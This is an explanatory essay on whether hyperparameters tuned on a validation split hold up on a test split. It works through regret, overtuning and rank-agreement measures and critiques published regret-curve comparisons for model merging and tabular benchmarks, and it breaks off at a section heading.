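# Does Tuning Hyperparameters on a Validation Split Carry Over to the Test Set?

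## Validation splits, test splits and regret

A hyperparameter is a setting that someone fixes before training a machine learning model. The standard example is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. Other examples are the number of layers in a neural network and the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model from becoming more complicated than its data can support. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the model, which are called parameters. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bischl, Binder and colleagues, 2021) describes hyperparameters as inputs to a learning algorithm and parameters as its output. A configuration is a choice of value for every hyperparameter.

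The choice of hyperparameters can matter a good deal. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 experiment on classifying product reviews as positive or negative. Carefully tuned logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, got 91.56% of them right, compared with 91.58% and 92.22% for two convolutional neural networks that were then the state of the art. Tuning also raised the win rate of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, from 50% to 66.5% in games against itself.

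Some hyperparameters control how models are merged rather than how they are trained. In *Investigating Cross-Modal Skill Injection*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) merge a model that handles images and text with a language model specialised in, say, Japanese or mathematics. They multiply each model's changes from a common base by a merging coefficient, then add the results. The coefficients are hyperparameters, and so is the density, which sets the share of those changes that enter the merge.

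People who tune a model usually try many configurations, score each on data they have set aside (the validation split), keep the best, and expect it to do well on new data too. That expectation involves several questions, and evidence that answers one can leave the others unanswered.

### Why there are three sets of data

Hyperparameters need to be chosen using data that played no part in training. Suppose training minimises the model's average error on its data plus λ times a penalty on large parameters, where λ is the regularisation strength. If the same procedure also chose λ, it would always pick the smallest value available, whatever the data, because lowering λ never increases the sum. Franceschi and colleagues point out that this defeats the purpose of the penalty. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the "one simple trick"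 that machine learning depends on.

Bischl and colleagues give an example that shows why a third set is needed. A classifier ignores its input and guesses at random between two equally common labels, and its hyperparameter does nothing, so its true accuracy is 50% in every configuration. On a validation split of 100 examples, chance gives the scores a standard deviation of 5 points, so the best of 50 configurations will typically score about 61%. The extra 11 points are luck and would vanish on fresh data. Trying more configurations or shrinking the validation split makes the exaggeration worse.

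The test split is used only to measure the configuration selected by tuning. It no longer serves that purpose if someone changes the model after seeing the test score. The usual remedy is to look at the test split once, at the end. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a way to reuse held-out data safely, by letting analysts access it only through a differentially private algorithm, whose answers barely depend on any single example. Xu and colleagues tune on a random 20% of each benchmark and test on the other 80%. They need no training split for the classic methods they tune, since merging involves no training.

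### Searching and scoring

Grid search tries every combination of a few chosen values for each hyperparameter. Xu and colleagues try five values for each of two merging coefficients, which makes 25 configurations. For methods that also have a density hyperparameter, they try four densities, which brings the total to 100. Each additional hyperparameter multiplies the number of configurations, and Bischl and colleagues advise against grid search for more than two or three hyperparameters.

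Random search draws each configuration at random from ranges that the user sets. It often works better than a grid because in many problems only a few of the hyperparameters have much effect. If just one of two hyperparameters matters, nine random draws try nine values of it, while a three-by-three grid tries only three in the same number of runs.

Bayesian optimisation uses the scores so far to decide which configuration to try next. It fits a fast statistical model that predicts the score of every untried configuration and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then picks a configuration with a high predicted score, a large uncertainty, or some of both. The aim is to need fewer trials, which matters when trials are expensive. Tuning a single merging method cost Xu and colleagues between about $1,600 and $8,000 per benchmark.

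Each configuration also needs a validation score, commonly from holdout or cross-validation. Holdout uses a single split, so more data for training leaves less for validation, and a small validation split gives a noisy score. Cross-validation divides the data into, say, five parts and trains five times, leaving out a different part for scoring each time, then averages the five scores. The average is less noisy but requires five training runs per configuration. Bischl and colleagues recommend five or ten parts for data sets of 500 to 50,000 examples and repeated cross-validation for smaller ones, and think holdout may be enough for larger ones. They would also accept a coarser method during the search than for the final measurement, because only the order of the configurations matters during the search.

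### A search over six configurations

Suppose someone tries six configurations, A to F, in that order, and records the percentage of correct answers on both splits. (A practitioner should not look at the test column while tuning. Researchers who study tuning record both columns so that they can compare them.)

| Configuration tried | Validation score | Test score | Incumbent | Test regret, among those tried so far | Overtuning | Meta-overfitting |
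|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 61 | A | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 64 | 66 | B | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 66 | 63 | C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 58 | 57 | C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 67 | 64 | E | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| F | 65 | 68 | E | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The incumbent is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Here the incumbents are, in order, A, B, C, C, E and E, so the search keeps E. The last three columns follow Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025). *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* defines these quantities for errors, where lower is better, so the signs flip for scores. Its definitions also use a model's true performance on new data, which a test split only estimates. This example treats the test scores as exact.

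**Test regret** is what the choice gives up on test data:

test regret = best test score among the configurations considered − test score of the incumbent

At the end, test regret is 68 − 64 = 4 points, because F would have been the better choice. Test regret depends on which configurations are considered. Right after B, it is 0 among the configurations tried so far, but 2 against the whole grid of six, because F hasn't been tried yet. Schneider and colleagues call the first version trajectory test regret. Their oracle test regret compares the incumbent with the best configuration anywhere in the search space, which is impractical to find in most real problems.

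**Normalised regret** puts regret on a scale from 0 to 1, so that results from different benchmarks become comparable. Xu and colleagues use this formula:

normalised regret after k trials = (g_max − g_best(k)) / (g_max − g_min)

Here g_max and g_min are the highest and lowest scores overall, and g_best(k) is the best score among the first k trials. The normalised test regret of a choice replaces g_best(k) with the incumbent's test score and takes the other two values from the test column. For E that gives (68 − 64) / (68 − 57) = 4/11, or 0.36. The result depends heavily on the worst configuration, so a grid with a few very bad configurations can make almost any sensible choice look close to optimal. If D had scored 17 on the test split instead of 57, the same 4-point loss would give a regret of 0.08.

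**Overtuning** compares the incumbent only with earlier incumbents:

overtuning = best test score among all incumbents so far − test score of the current incumbent

The search selected B, which has a test score of 66, and later replaced it with configurations that scored higher on validation data. It ended on a configuration with a test score of 64, so overtuning is 2. F doesn't count toward overtuning because it never had the best validation score, so in the last row of the table test regret rises from 2 to 4 while overtuning stays at 2. Overtuning can also shrink, as it did when E replaced C.

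To compare searches, Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest improvement any incumbent achieved over the first configuration. In the example that improvement is 66 − 61 = 5 points, so relative overtuning is 2/5, or 0.4. A value of 1 means the search lost everything it gained, and a value above 1 means it ended up worse than where it started. The ratio is not very informative when the possible gain is tiny, because a trivial loss can make it huge. Schneider and colleagues also reanalysed recorded searches and found no overtuning in about 60% of runs.

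Low overtuning does not guarantee good performance. Stopping after A would give no overtuning, and no regret among the configurations tried, but the test score would be 61, whereas the full search reached 64. Schneider and colleagues give the same warning, and advise comparing final test scores as well as overtuning whenever two searches try different configurations.

**Meta-overfitting** is the amount by which the incumbent's validation score overstates its test score:

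meta-overfitting = validation score of the incumbent − test score of the incumbent

For E it is 67 − 64 = 3. It can be negative, as it was for A and B.

Two more measures deal with the whole list of configurations and ignore the incumbent. Both express **rank agreement**, and both run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Spearman's coefficient ranks the configurations on each split and looks at d, the difference between a configuration's two ranks. With n configurations and no ties,

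Spearman's coefficient = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

From best to worst, the validation order is E, C, F, B, A, D and the test order is F, B, E, C, A, D. A and D keep their places, and the other four each move by two. The squared differences therefore add up to 16, and Spearman's rank correlation coefficient is 1 − 96/210 = 0.54.

Kendall's coefficient counts pairs. A pair is concordant if both splits put the same configuration ahead, and discordant if they disagree:

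Kendall's coefficient = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n × (n − 1) / 2)

Six configurations make 15 pairs. The splits disagree on four of them (E and F, E and B, C and F, C and B) and agree on 11, so the coefficient is (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47. It is the easier of the two coefficients to interpret, because these counts mean there is a 73% chance that the validation split ranks a randomly chosen pair in the same order as the test split. Some disagreement is normal because both splits are finite samples.

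### Accuracy, ranking and cost

Meta-overfitting measures how accurate the validation score is, while the rank coefficients measure how similarly the two splits order the configurations. Test regret is how much worse the chosen configuration performs on the test set than the best one available, and overtuning is the part of that loss that comes from abandoning a better incumbent. These measures are easy to confuse because they all tend to improve with more data, but a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. In the table below, the test scores change while the validation scores stay fixed, so the search always keeps E.

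| Test scores of A, B, C, D, E, F | Meta-overfitting | Kendall's coefficient | Test regret, whole grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61, 66, 63, 57, 64, 68 (the original example) | 3 | 0.47 | 4 |
| 50, 54, 56, 48, 57, 55 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 60, 64, 80, 58, 67, 65 | 0 | 0.87 | 13 |
| 65, 64, 62, 66, 67, 63 | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |

With test scores of 50, 54, 56, 48, 57 and 55, every configuration does exactly 10 points worse than on validation data, perhaps because the test questions are harder. Reporting 67 as E's performance would overstate it by 10 points, but E is still the best configuration to keep. Schneider and colleagues point out that a gap of the same size for every configuration cannot produce overtuning. Overtuning does require a gap for at least one incumbent. If validation and test scores were equal for every incumbent, each new incumbent would have a higher test score than the last, as well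 as a higher validation score.

The worrying case is the one where C scores 80. Validation and test scores match exactly for every configuration except C, and the two rankings differ only in the order of the top two. But the search drops C for trailing E by one point on validation data, which loses 13 points on test data. A rank coefficient doesn't reflect this loss, because it weights a swap between the two best configurations the same as a swap between the two worst and ignores the size of the gap between them.

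In the last row, the validation and test rankings have the same setting in first place but differ almost everywhere below it, so choosing on the validation split loses no test performance. The differences would still mislead someone who wanted to draw conclusions about the whole grid, such as which range of merging coefficients works well.

Schneider and colleagues argue that meta-overfitting is not central to tuning, because finite data should produce some gap and the validation score serves mainly to rank configurations. Bischl and colleagues likewise hold that biased scores don't harm the search as long as the ranking is right. This seems correct for choosing a configuration, though if anything a fully correct ranking is more than the search needs. It only has to put the best configuration first, or one that scores nearly as well, and the order of the rest doesn't matter.

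## Published regret-curve comparisons and what they can show

A regret curve shows how far the best configuration found so far in a search falls short of the best one available. When the curves for the validation and test splits fall together, whether this shows that tuning carried over depends mostly on which test score the test curve uses. It can use the best test score found so far, or the test score of the configuration that the validation split would have picked. These give very different evidence, and plots don't always label which one they show.

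### One plot from thirty grids

Xu and colleagues tuned three merging methods on ten model-benchmark pairs. Task Arithmetic has only the merging coefficients to tune, so it has ten grids of 25 configurations. TIES and DARE also have a density (DARE drops a random share of the changes and scales up the rest), so together they have twenty grids of 100.

The study compared six search methods, including random search and Bayesian optimisation. Each method got 40 evaluations for Task Arithmetic and 60 for TIES and DARE, and ran 10 times from different random seeds. Each method's score was its normalised regret divided by that of random search. Bayesian optimisation had the lowest median score.

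All of these searches used only the 20% of each benchmark set aside for tuning. To justify this, Xu and colleagues compare normalised regret on the validation and test splits in an appendix. They report strong agreement across all scenarios and call the validation split a "faithful proxy" for test performance. Their plot covers only one of the thirty grids, DARE on CMMMU, a benchmark of Chinese questions about images. They don't report a correlation or rank coefficient for it, or the size of the gap between the curves.

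Some of their conclusions don't depend on the plot. For example, test data can't overturn a finding that Bayesian optimisation reaches the best validation score in fewer trials than random search, because that finding is only about the validation split. Their main results also include some held-out evidence that tuning found something useful. The tuned DARE merge scored 28.5 on the CMMMU test questions, compared with 22.6 for the unmerged model and 26.5 for NaN, a merging method that needs no tuning. These scores don't show how much better another configuration on the same grid would have done, which is what the regret curves are for.

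### Whether the curves rest on interpolated scores

Merging and scoring a model for every trial of every search would have taken too much computation, so Xu and colleagues ran the searches on a surrogate that approximates the real scores. They fitted a smooth surface to the recorded grid by radial basis function interpolation, which predicts the score at a new point from a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the known points. The searches must have tried points between the recorded ones, at least for Task Arithmetic, because 40 evaluations are more than the 25 configurations on its grid.

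To check the surface, Xu and colleagues removed one interior grid point, fitted the surface to the rest, predicted the missing score, and repeated this 20 times. For DARE on CMMMU, the typical error was 9.27% of the range of scores. Across the thirty grids, it ranged from 4.45% to 20.35% and was below 10% in 14 of them. They consider this good enough for comparing search methods, which only have to find the right region. That seems fair, but the check only tests how well the surface predicts scores from the same grid, not whether validation and test scores agree.

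The validation-test plot probably doesn't use the interpolated surface, because its description refers to the grid of recorded configurations and the paper doesn't describe a second surface fitted to test scores. But the main text uses the phrase "optimization trajectories" when it refers to the plot, so some doubt remains. If the curves did come from interpolated scores, an error of 9.27% of the range would be about 0.09 on the normalised regret scale, which is larger than many of the differences that matter near the end of a search. Interpolation also couldn't add evidence about the relation between the two splits, because everything known about it would still come from 100 pairs of scores.

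### Two kinds of test curve

The six configurations A to F from the earlier example illustrate the difference between the curves. All entries below are normalised regret, with the best and worst of the six on each split as reference points.

| Configuration tried | Validation, best so far | Test, best so far | Test, validation incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
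| C | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| E | 0 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

The two "best so far" columns are **separate best-so-far curves**, each following the top score on its own split, whichever configuration produced it. The validation curve reaches zero because of E and the test curve because of F, but only one of those configurations can be deployed. The last column is the **incumbent test curve**, which follows the test result of the configuration the search would keep. It rises when the search moves from B to C and ends at 0.36.

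Separate best-so-far curves can only fall or stay level, because another trial never takes away a good score that the search has already found. In random order, it is even possible to work out how fast they fall. Suppose there are n configurations, with rank 1 the best, and the search has tried k of them. The k ranks already drawn divide the other n − k into k + 1 gaps: one above the best rank drawn, one below the worst, and the rest in between. Since the order is random, every gap has the same expected size, (n − k)/(k + 1). The best rank drawn comes immediately after the top gap, so

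expected best rank after k tries = (n − k)/(k + 1) + 1 = (n + 1)/(k + 1)

With 100 configurations, the expected best rank is 50.5 after one try, about 9.2 after 10, 2.5 after 40 and 1.7 after 60. The derivation uses only one data set, so the test curve falls equally fast, on average, whether the test split ranks the configurations in the same order as the validation split, in an unrelated order or in reverse.

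If the validation and test rankings are unrelated, the incumbent (the configuration with the best validation score so far) is a random pick with respect to test performance. Its expected test rank stays at 50.5 out of 100, whether the search has tried 10, 60 or 100 configurations.

Regret curves plot scores rather than ranks, so their heights also depend on how the scores are spread on each split. This rarely makes the curves differ much, because the same models answer the same kind of question on both splits and the spreads tend to be similar. Dividing by each split's score range removes much of the remaining difference.

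The timing of the drops in a single run of separate curves gives some information. When configurations are tried in random order, the kth try sets a new best on each split with probability 1/k, so 100 configurations produce an average of about 4.2 improvements per split after the first try. These improvements all happen at the same tries if the two splits rank the configurations identically. If the rankings are unrelated, both splits improve at try k with probability 1/k², and only about 0.6 improvements coincide on average. Averaging the curves over many runs removes this information because the drops blur into a smooth slope.

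If a search method chose the order of the trials using validation scores, the speed of the fall would also give some evidence. If the best-so-far test curve falls faster in that order than in random order, regions with good validation scores must tend to have good test scores too. Xu and colleagues don't state which order their plot uses, and they don't show a random-order curve for comparison.

### Which curve did Xu and colleagues plot?

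The paper doesn't explain how the test regret curve was computed. Its formula for normalised regret uses the best value observed within the first k evaluations. Applying that formula separately to the validation and test scores gives each its own best-so-far curve. If the curves were computed this way, almost any two columns of similarly spread numbers would produce the close agreement in the plot, so that agreement provides almost no support for the claim that validation scores are a faithful proxy for test scores.

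But they also write that validation-based optimisation "effectively generalizes to unseen test data", which would be a sensible description if the plot shows the incumbent's test curve. In that case, the plot is evidence for this claim, though from a single grid.

Other benchmark papers state this explicitly. *NAS-Bench-NLP* (2020), a collection of recorded training runs for language-model architectures, defines regret at time t as L(t) − L\*. Plotting this regret gives an incumbent test curve, because L(t) is the test log perplexity (an error measure) of the architecture with the best validation perplexity so far. L\* is the lowest test log perplexity in the collection, 4.36. Klein and Hutter (2019), in *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization*, likewise plot the test regret of the configuration with the best validation performance. They had trained all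 62,208 configurations of a small neural network four times on each of four data sets, so they could simulate 500 independent runs of every search method by looking up the scores.

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, use random searches of about 400 tries. After each try, they take the configuration with the best validation score so far and record its test score. They repeat this for 15 shuffled orders of the same search, which takes little compute because it reuses recorded scores. Shuffling removes the luck of the search order but not of the split, because all 15 orders use the same validation data.

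The term "test regret" needs checking because its baseline may not be the best test accuracy. *Learning to Rank Ace Neural Architectures via Normalized Discounted Cumulative Gain* (2021) measures it from the test accuracy of the architecture with the best validation accuracy. A search that finds that architecture has zero regret even if others have higher test accuracy, and a search that finds one of those others has negative regret. This definition suits comparisons of search methods, but it excludes the test accuracy lost by choosing on validation data.

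### How far an incumbent test curve should fall

Suppose the plot does show an incumbent test curve. How strongly must the two splits agree to produce a falling one? A simple model gives an answer. Put the scores on each split on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let V be a configuration's validation score and T its test score. If the two have a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ, then

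T = ρV + √(1 − ρ²) × W

where W is a standard normal variable independent of V. The search looks only at V, so it has no way to favour configurations with a high W, and W averages zero for the winner. That leaves

expected test score of the incumbent after k tries = ρ × m(k)

where m(k) is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100.

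The best test score among 100 configurations also has an expected value of 2.51, and the worst −2.51. With a correlation of 0.8, the incumbent's expected test score after 100 tries is 0.8 × 2.51 = 2.01, half a standard deviation below the best. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.25, so choosing on validation data loses 1.25 standard deviations. That is half the gain, relative to an average configuration, from choosing the configuration with the best test score. Dividing these losses by the expected range, 5.02, gives a final normalised regret of about (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation.

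| Correlation | Incumbent's expected test score, 10 tries | Incumbent's expected test score, 100 tries | Approximate final normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 2.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

All the curves start at about 0.5 because the first configuration is an average one. Any positive correlation then makes the incumbent test curve fall, so a fall is evidence only that the splits are related, which few people doubt. The height at which the curve levels off is far more informative. In this model, the incumbent ends up about fifth or sixth out of 100 on test data when the correlation is 0.8, and around 18th when it is 0.5.

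If the test curve in Xu and colleagues' plot follows the incumbent and stays close to a validation curve that falls to zero, the agreement is informative, because a correlation of 0.5 would normally leave a visible gap. But the end of the curve depends on one configuration. Once a search has tried the whole grid, it reaches the same incumbent whatever order it followed, so averaging 10,000 runs instead of 10 doesn't change the final test score. By a rough calculation in the same model, about one grid in six would end with a normalised regret below 0.05 even at a correlation of 0.5. One plot therefore can't rule out a correlation that low, though thirty plots of the same kind would make it much less plausible.

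The model is crude. Neighbouring points on a grid tend to have similar scores, so 100 configurations are worth fewer than 100 independent draws. The formula for the incumbent assumes only a straight-line relation between validation scores and average test scores, but that relation can bend among the top scores, where the search finds its incumbent. The calculation also measures regret against the best recorded test score, which is itself partly due to luck.

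### One collapsed configuration can hide the loss

A very bad configuration shrinks normalised regret, as the earlier example with configuration D showed, and can shrink it enough to hide a weak correlation. Suppose a grid's test scores run from 22.5 to 28.5 and the search picks a configuration 1.5 points below the best. Its normalised regret is 0.25, which is typical of a 0.5 correlation. If the worst merge had failed completely and scored 0, the same loss would give 0.05, which looks nearly perfect. The rest of the test curve would shrink too, and so would the validation curve if the merge also failed on the validation split, as it presumably would. The gap between the two curves would then be hard to see.

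Merges can fail badly. In Xu and colleagues' results for Idefics2, a model that handles images and text, Task Arithmetic scored 75.9 on a benchmark of following instructions about images. Two other merging methods, RegMean and WUDI, scored 4.9 and 5.3, below the unmerged model's 9.8. Those two methods aren't part of any tuning grid, so they only illustrate how low a failed merge can score. The grids range from both coefficients at 0.1 to both at 0.9 and may include failed merges too, but the paper doesn't report their lowest scores.

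The problem also occurs outside merging. Klein and Hutter found many configurations with errors orders of magnitude above the average. Grinsztajn and colleagues avoid using the worst model when they normalise because, they argue, the worst scores come from outliers and don't reflect how hard a data set is. They set zero at the 10% quantile of test scores for classification and at the median for regression, where they also raise negative normalised scores to zero.

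Normalising each split by its own range can make the validation and test curves coincide even when test scores are all 10 points lower than validation scores, or spread out twice as widely. Overlapping curves are therefore no evidence that the validation score accurately predicts the test score.

### Incumbent test curves on 51 tasks

A more recent comparison avoids the main ambiguity. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations*, Witting, Yan and Viering (2026) studied how results on earlier tasks can speed up tuning on a new one. They used recorded results for 3,623 configurations of 23 algorithms on 51 tasks from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark for prediction from tables of data. A smaller benchmark used only the 201 configurations of XGBoost, an algorithm that combines many decision trees.

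The recorded results contain a separate score for each cross-validation fold, or held-out part of the data. Witting and colleagues assigned half the folds on each task to validation and half to testing, and gave the search methods only the validation scores. They calculated test regret by comparing the configuration that had the best validation score so far against the whole candidate set, so the curve is unambiguously an incumbent test curve.

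They found that validation regret was consistently a little lower than test regret, and that the two declined together. The gap was similar for most search methods and slightly larger for Active Testing, which picks the next configuration using tasks with similar past results. They judged that reporting validation regret would not have changed their main conclusions, which is plausible given how much the methods differed. Averaged over 200 evaluations on the large benchmark, normalised test regret was 0.122 for their best method, 0.165 for Active Testing and 0.195 for random search.

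The two benchmarks test different things because 200 evaluations cover very different shares of their candidates. With 3,623 candidates, the best one random search finds in 200 evaluations has an expected validation rank of 3,624/201, or about 18, so validation regret stays above zero. On the XGBoost benchmark, 200 evaluations cover all but one of the candidates, so nearly every search must finish with the same incumbent and both curves have to level off. Witting and colleagues observe that the curves stop improving together and attribute this to the limited search space, which is surely right. The height at which the test curve levels off is therefore almost entirely due to choosing on validation data. That height is the most useful number in the comparison for the present question, but the paper's text doesn't give it.

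The validation folds and test folds are not fully independent, because they usually share rows. Erickson and colleagues repeat three-fold cross-validation 10 times for data sets with fewer than 2,500 rows and three times for the others. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) counts 17 data sets with 30 folds and 34 with nine. Each repeat holds out every row exactly once, so a row is held out in several folds, usually including both validation and test folds.

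Witting and colleagues don't say how they assigned the folds. If they split the list of folds in order, every row appears in both halves. If they split it at random, about 83% of rows would appear in both halves with nine folds, and practically all of them with 30. Each fold's model has its own training data, but a configuration that happens to suit the rows in a data set still scores better on both halves. This makes the agreement look better than it would on new rows, so the small gap is best read as a lower limit.

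Witting and colleagues report scores on a scale where the best score on a task is 1 and the median is 0. One collapsed configuration barely moves the median, so this avoids the worst problem of range normalisation. But a regret of 0.1 on this scale is a different amount from a regret of 0.1 in Xu and colleagues' paper. In the normal model above, the losses for correlations of 0.8 and 0.5 are 0.20 and 0.50 on this scale, twice their values on the range scale.

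It is unclear how they scaled the validation curve. They could have used the best and median scores from the validation folds, or the same reference scores for both curves. The choice can't turn a falling curve into a rising one, but it affects the size of the gap, which is the quantity of interest. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026), which also uses TabArena, states that it scales raw test errors using the best and median error on each split.

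Despite these reservations, the comparison is much better evidence than a single plot from one grid, because it follows the configuration a user would keep, on 51 tasks. But it covers an easier situation than most tuning. Each validation score averages several folds that together cover most or all of the rows, while Xu and colleagues used one random fifth of a benchmark, and a small split gives noisier scores.

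### More telling checks on the same grid

Drawing a range-normalised test curve for a recorded grid requires the best and worst test scores on it, so anyone who draws one has presumably scored every configuration on both splits. For DARE on CMMMU, that means 100 pairs of scores, which could support much sharper checks than a pair of curves. Most of these checks need only some computing time if someone kept the model's answer to each question.

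If the test scores don't exist yet, producing them is the main expense. Tuning DARE on CMMMU cost Xu and colleagues about $2,040 and took almost 30 hours on one GPU. If those figures cover only the 20% used for tuning, scoring the same grid on the other 80% would take about four times as many model answers.

#### Incumbent test regret in raw points

The most direct check is to report how many points the final incumbent loses to the best configuration on the test split, with an interval. Raw points don't depend on the worst configuration, and readers can judge whether a loss of 0.3 or 3 points matters. The interval can be estimated by redrawing the test questions at random many times, each time using the same questions for every configuration.

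The configuration that scores best on the test split does so partly by luck, so the simple difference overstates the loss on average. Marchenko and Somov (2026) show how much this can matter in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*. They studied methods that search for a better prompt for a language model, using the task of recognising toxic comments in six languages. For 12 searches, they compared the prompt chosen on validation data with the other candidates that the search had considered. They scored each prompt by its accuracy on the worst of the six languages, averaged over toxic and harmless comments. By the simple difference, the best candidate beat the chosen prompt by 2.1 points on average.

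They then picked the best candidate on half of the test examples and compared it with the chosen prompt on the other half, averaging over 200 random splits. The loss became −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 1.1. The candidates were so similar that choosing the wrong one made little difference.

Marchenko and Somov describe this estimate as free of selection bias. It has no upward bias, but it can underestimate the loss, because half the test data may fail to pick out the truly best candidate and any other candidate makes the loss look smaller. The two figures are best seen as bracketing the true loss on average. Their results also show how little one search can establish. In one of the 12 searches, the loss was 4.7 points even by the more careful method, and it still wasn't statistically significant. A single grid may well produce an interval too wide to be reassuring, which a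 pair of smooth curves would not reveal.

#### Rank agreement among the top configurations

Computing a rank correlation over the whole grid takes one line of code. *NN-Former* (2025) reports a Kendall coefficient of 0.889 between validation and test accuracy on NAS-Bench-201, a set of recorded image-classification architectures, so about 94% of architecture pairs rank in the same order on both splits. If Xu and colleagues' plot shows separate curves, one such coefficient would have been more informative than the plot.

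But a high rank correlation can come mainly from separating terrible configurations from decent ones, so it is better to calculate it for the top 10% or 20% as well. Klein and Hutter did this for a related question, whether short training runs rank configurations in the same way as full ones. The correlation fell when they kept only the best configurations, because their final scores were closer together. The same should happen between validation and test splits. *Learning to Rank Ace Neural Architectures* gives an example from the ImageNet version of NAS-Bench-201. Its search nearly always found the architecture with the best validation accuracy, but over 50 runs the architectures it found ranked an average of 2.14 per thousand from the top on test accuracy.

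That example also shows why a low coefficient among the top configurations isn't necessarily a problem. A rank of 2.14 in a thousand is excellent, even if the order among the leaders is close to random. The coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without the raw scores. It will also be imprecise, since the top tenth of a 100-point grid contains only ten configurations, or 45 pairs. It also depends on which split is used to select the top configurations. Selecting them by validation score matches what a practitioner could do.

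#### Shuffled pairings

Randomly reassigning the test scores to configurations and redrawing the curves, perhaps a thousand times, shows what a plot would look like if the splits were unrelated. For separate best-so-far curves in random order, the average test curve would not change, so the original agreement between the validation and test curves is no evidence that the splits are related. The incumbent test curve would, on average, be flat at the mean test score, so any real fall in the original would stand out.

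Marchenko and Somov make a similar comparison with chance by resampling the test examples. On a benchmark of English comments, the best of 36 prompts raised accuracy on the worst-served group by 1.9 points over the starting prompt, which is less than the 2.7-point best gain that chance alone would produce on average.

Shuffling takes almost no compute, but passing the test shows only that validation and test scores have some relation, and a correlation of 0.3 might pass. The test can also be too easy to pass on a grid. Scores usually change smoothly from one merging coefficient to the next, and two smooth but unrelated surfaces can line up by accident much more often than two shuffled lists. A fairer version would keep neighbours together, for example by reversing one or more of the grid's axes on the test side. A small grid allows only a few such rearrangements, so the comparison would be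 rough.

#### Repeated splits

Xu and colleagues drew one random 20% of each benchmark. With the answers to individual questions on file, they could draw a different 20% two hundred times, choose a configuration each time, and record its regret on the remaining 80%. Merging involves no training, so new splits would require no new models. This would give a distribution of regret values instead of a single value that may have been lucky. It would also show whether the search consistently selects the same configuration or switches among several equally good ones.

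A single split can mislead even when it looks as precise as any other. Marchenko and Somov compared prompts on 12 random halves of a test set for judging whether one sentence contradicts another. The average width of the confidence intervals hardly varied between the halves, but the share of prompt pairs with a clear difference ranged from 19.6% to 41.9%.

Repeated splits all reuse the same questions, so their spread understates how much results would vary on a new benchmark. They also can't show whether DARE on CMMMU is typical. The obvious way to find out is to run the same checks on the other 29 grids, since one good example could easily hide large losses on a few of them.

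## How sampling noise limits rank agreement

In the normal model above, the loss from choosing on validation data depends on the correlation between validation and test scores. If both splits are random samples of the same kind of question, that correlation depends on how much the configurations really differ and how noisy their scores are. A rough guess at both is enough to predict how well a split will rank configurations.

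### True quality plus sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar questions. A configuration's true quality is the average score it would get on the whole supply. Its observed scores are then

validation score = true quality + validation error

test score = true quality + test error

If the errors are independent of each other and of true quality, the two scores have only true quality in common, so their covariance is the variance of true quality. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

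correlation = q² / √((q² + s_v²) × (q² + s_t²))

Here q is the standard deviation of true quality across the grid, and s_v and s_t are the standard errors of the validation and test scores. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions.

Suppose a benchmark has 900 questions, with 180 for validation and 720 for testing, the same 20–80 split Xu and colleagues used. If accuracy is near 28%, about what their tuned DARE merge scored on CMMMU, the standard error is about 3.3 points on the validation split and 1.7 points on the test split.

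If true quality has a standard deviation of 5 points across the grid, the correlation between validation and test scores is about 0.79. Among top configurations whose true quality varies by only 1 point, it is about 0.15. For normally distributed scores, Kendall's coefficient is (2/π) × arcsin(correlation), so about 79% of pairs across the whole grid would be in the same order on both splits, but only 55% of pairs among the top configurations, compared with 50% by chance. A split of this size can rule out the bad regions of a grid and still fail to identify the best configuration.

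Noise in the test split causes part of the disagreement between validation and test rankings, but it doesn't make the practitioner's choice of configuration any worse. Among the leading configurations, even a validation score that measured true quality exactly would have a correlation of only 0.51 with the test score. The actual validation score has a correlation of 0.29 with true quality, almost twice its correlation of 0.15 with the test score.

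Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found a similar pattern when they asked how well small language models predict the ranking of larger ones trained on 25 different data sets. For each benchmark, they divided the spread of the small models' scores by the typical fluctuation of one model's score near the end of training. This ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of pairs of data sets that small and large models ranked the same way. Neither the spread nor the noise alone predicted much. Their noise comes from training rather than from the choice of questions, so the result is support only by analogy, but the same ratio matters in the formula.

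The formula assumes that questions are independent draws, but in many benchmarks they aren't. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage. Miller found that its standard error was 1.34 points after accounting for this grouping, compared with 0.44 points when the grouping was ignored. Putting questions about the same passage on both sides of a split can also inflate the agreement between the two sides, as shared rows can in Witting and colleagues' comparison.

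### Configurations answer the same questions

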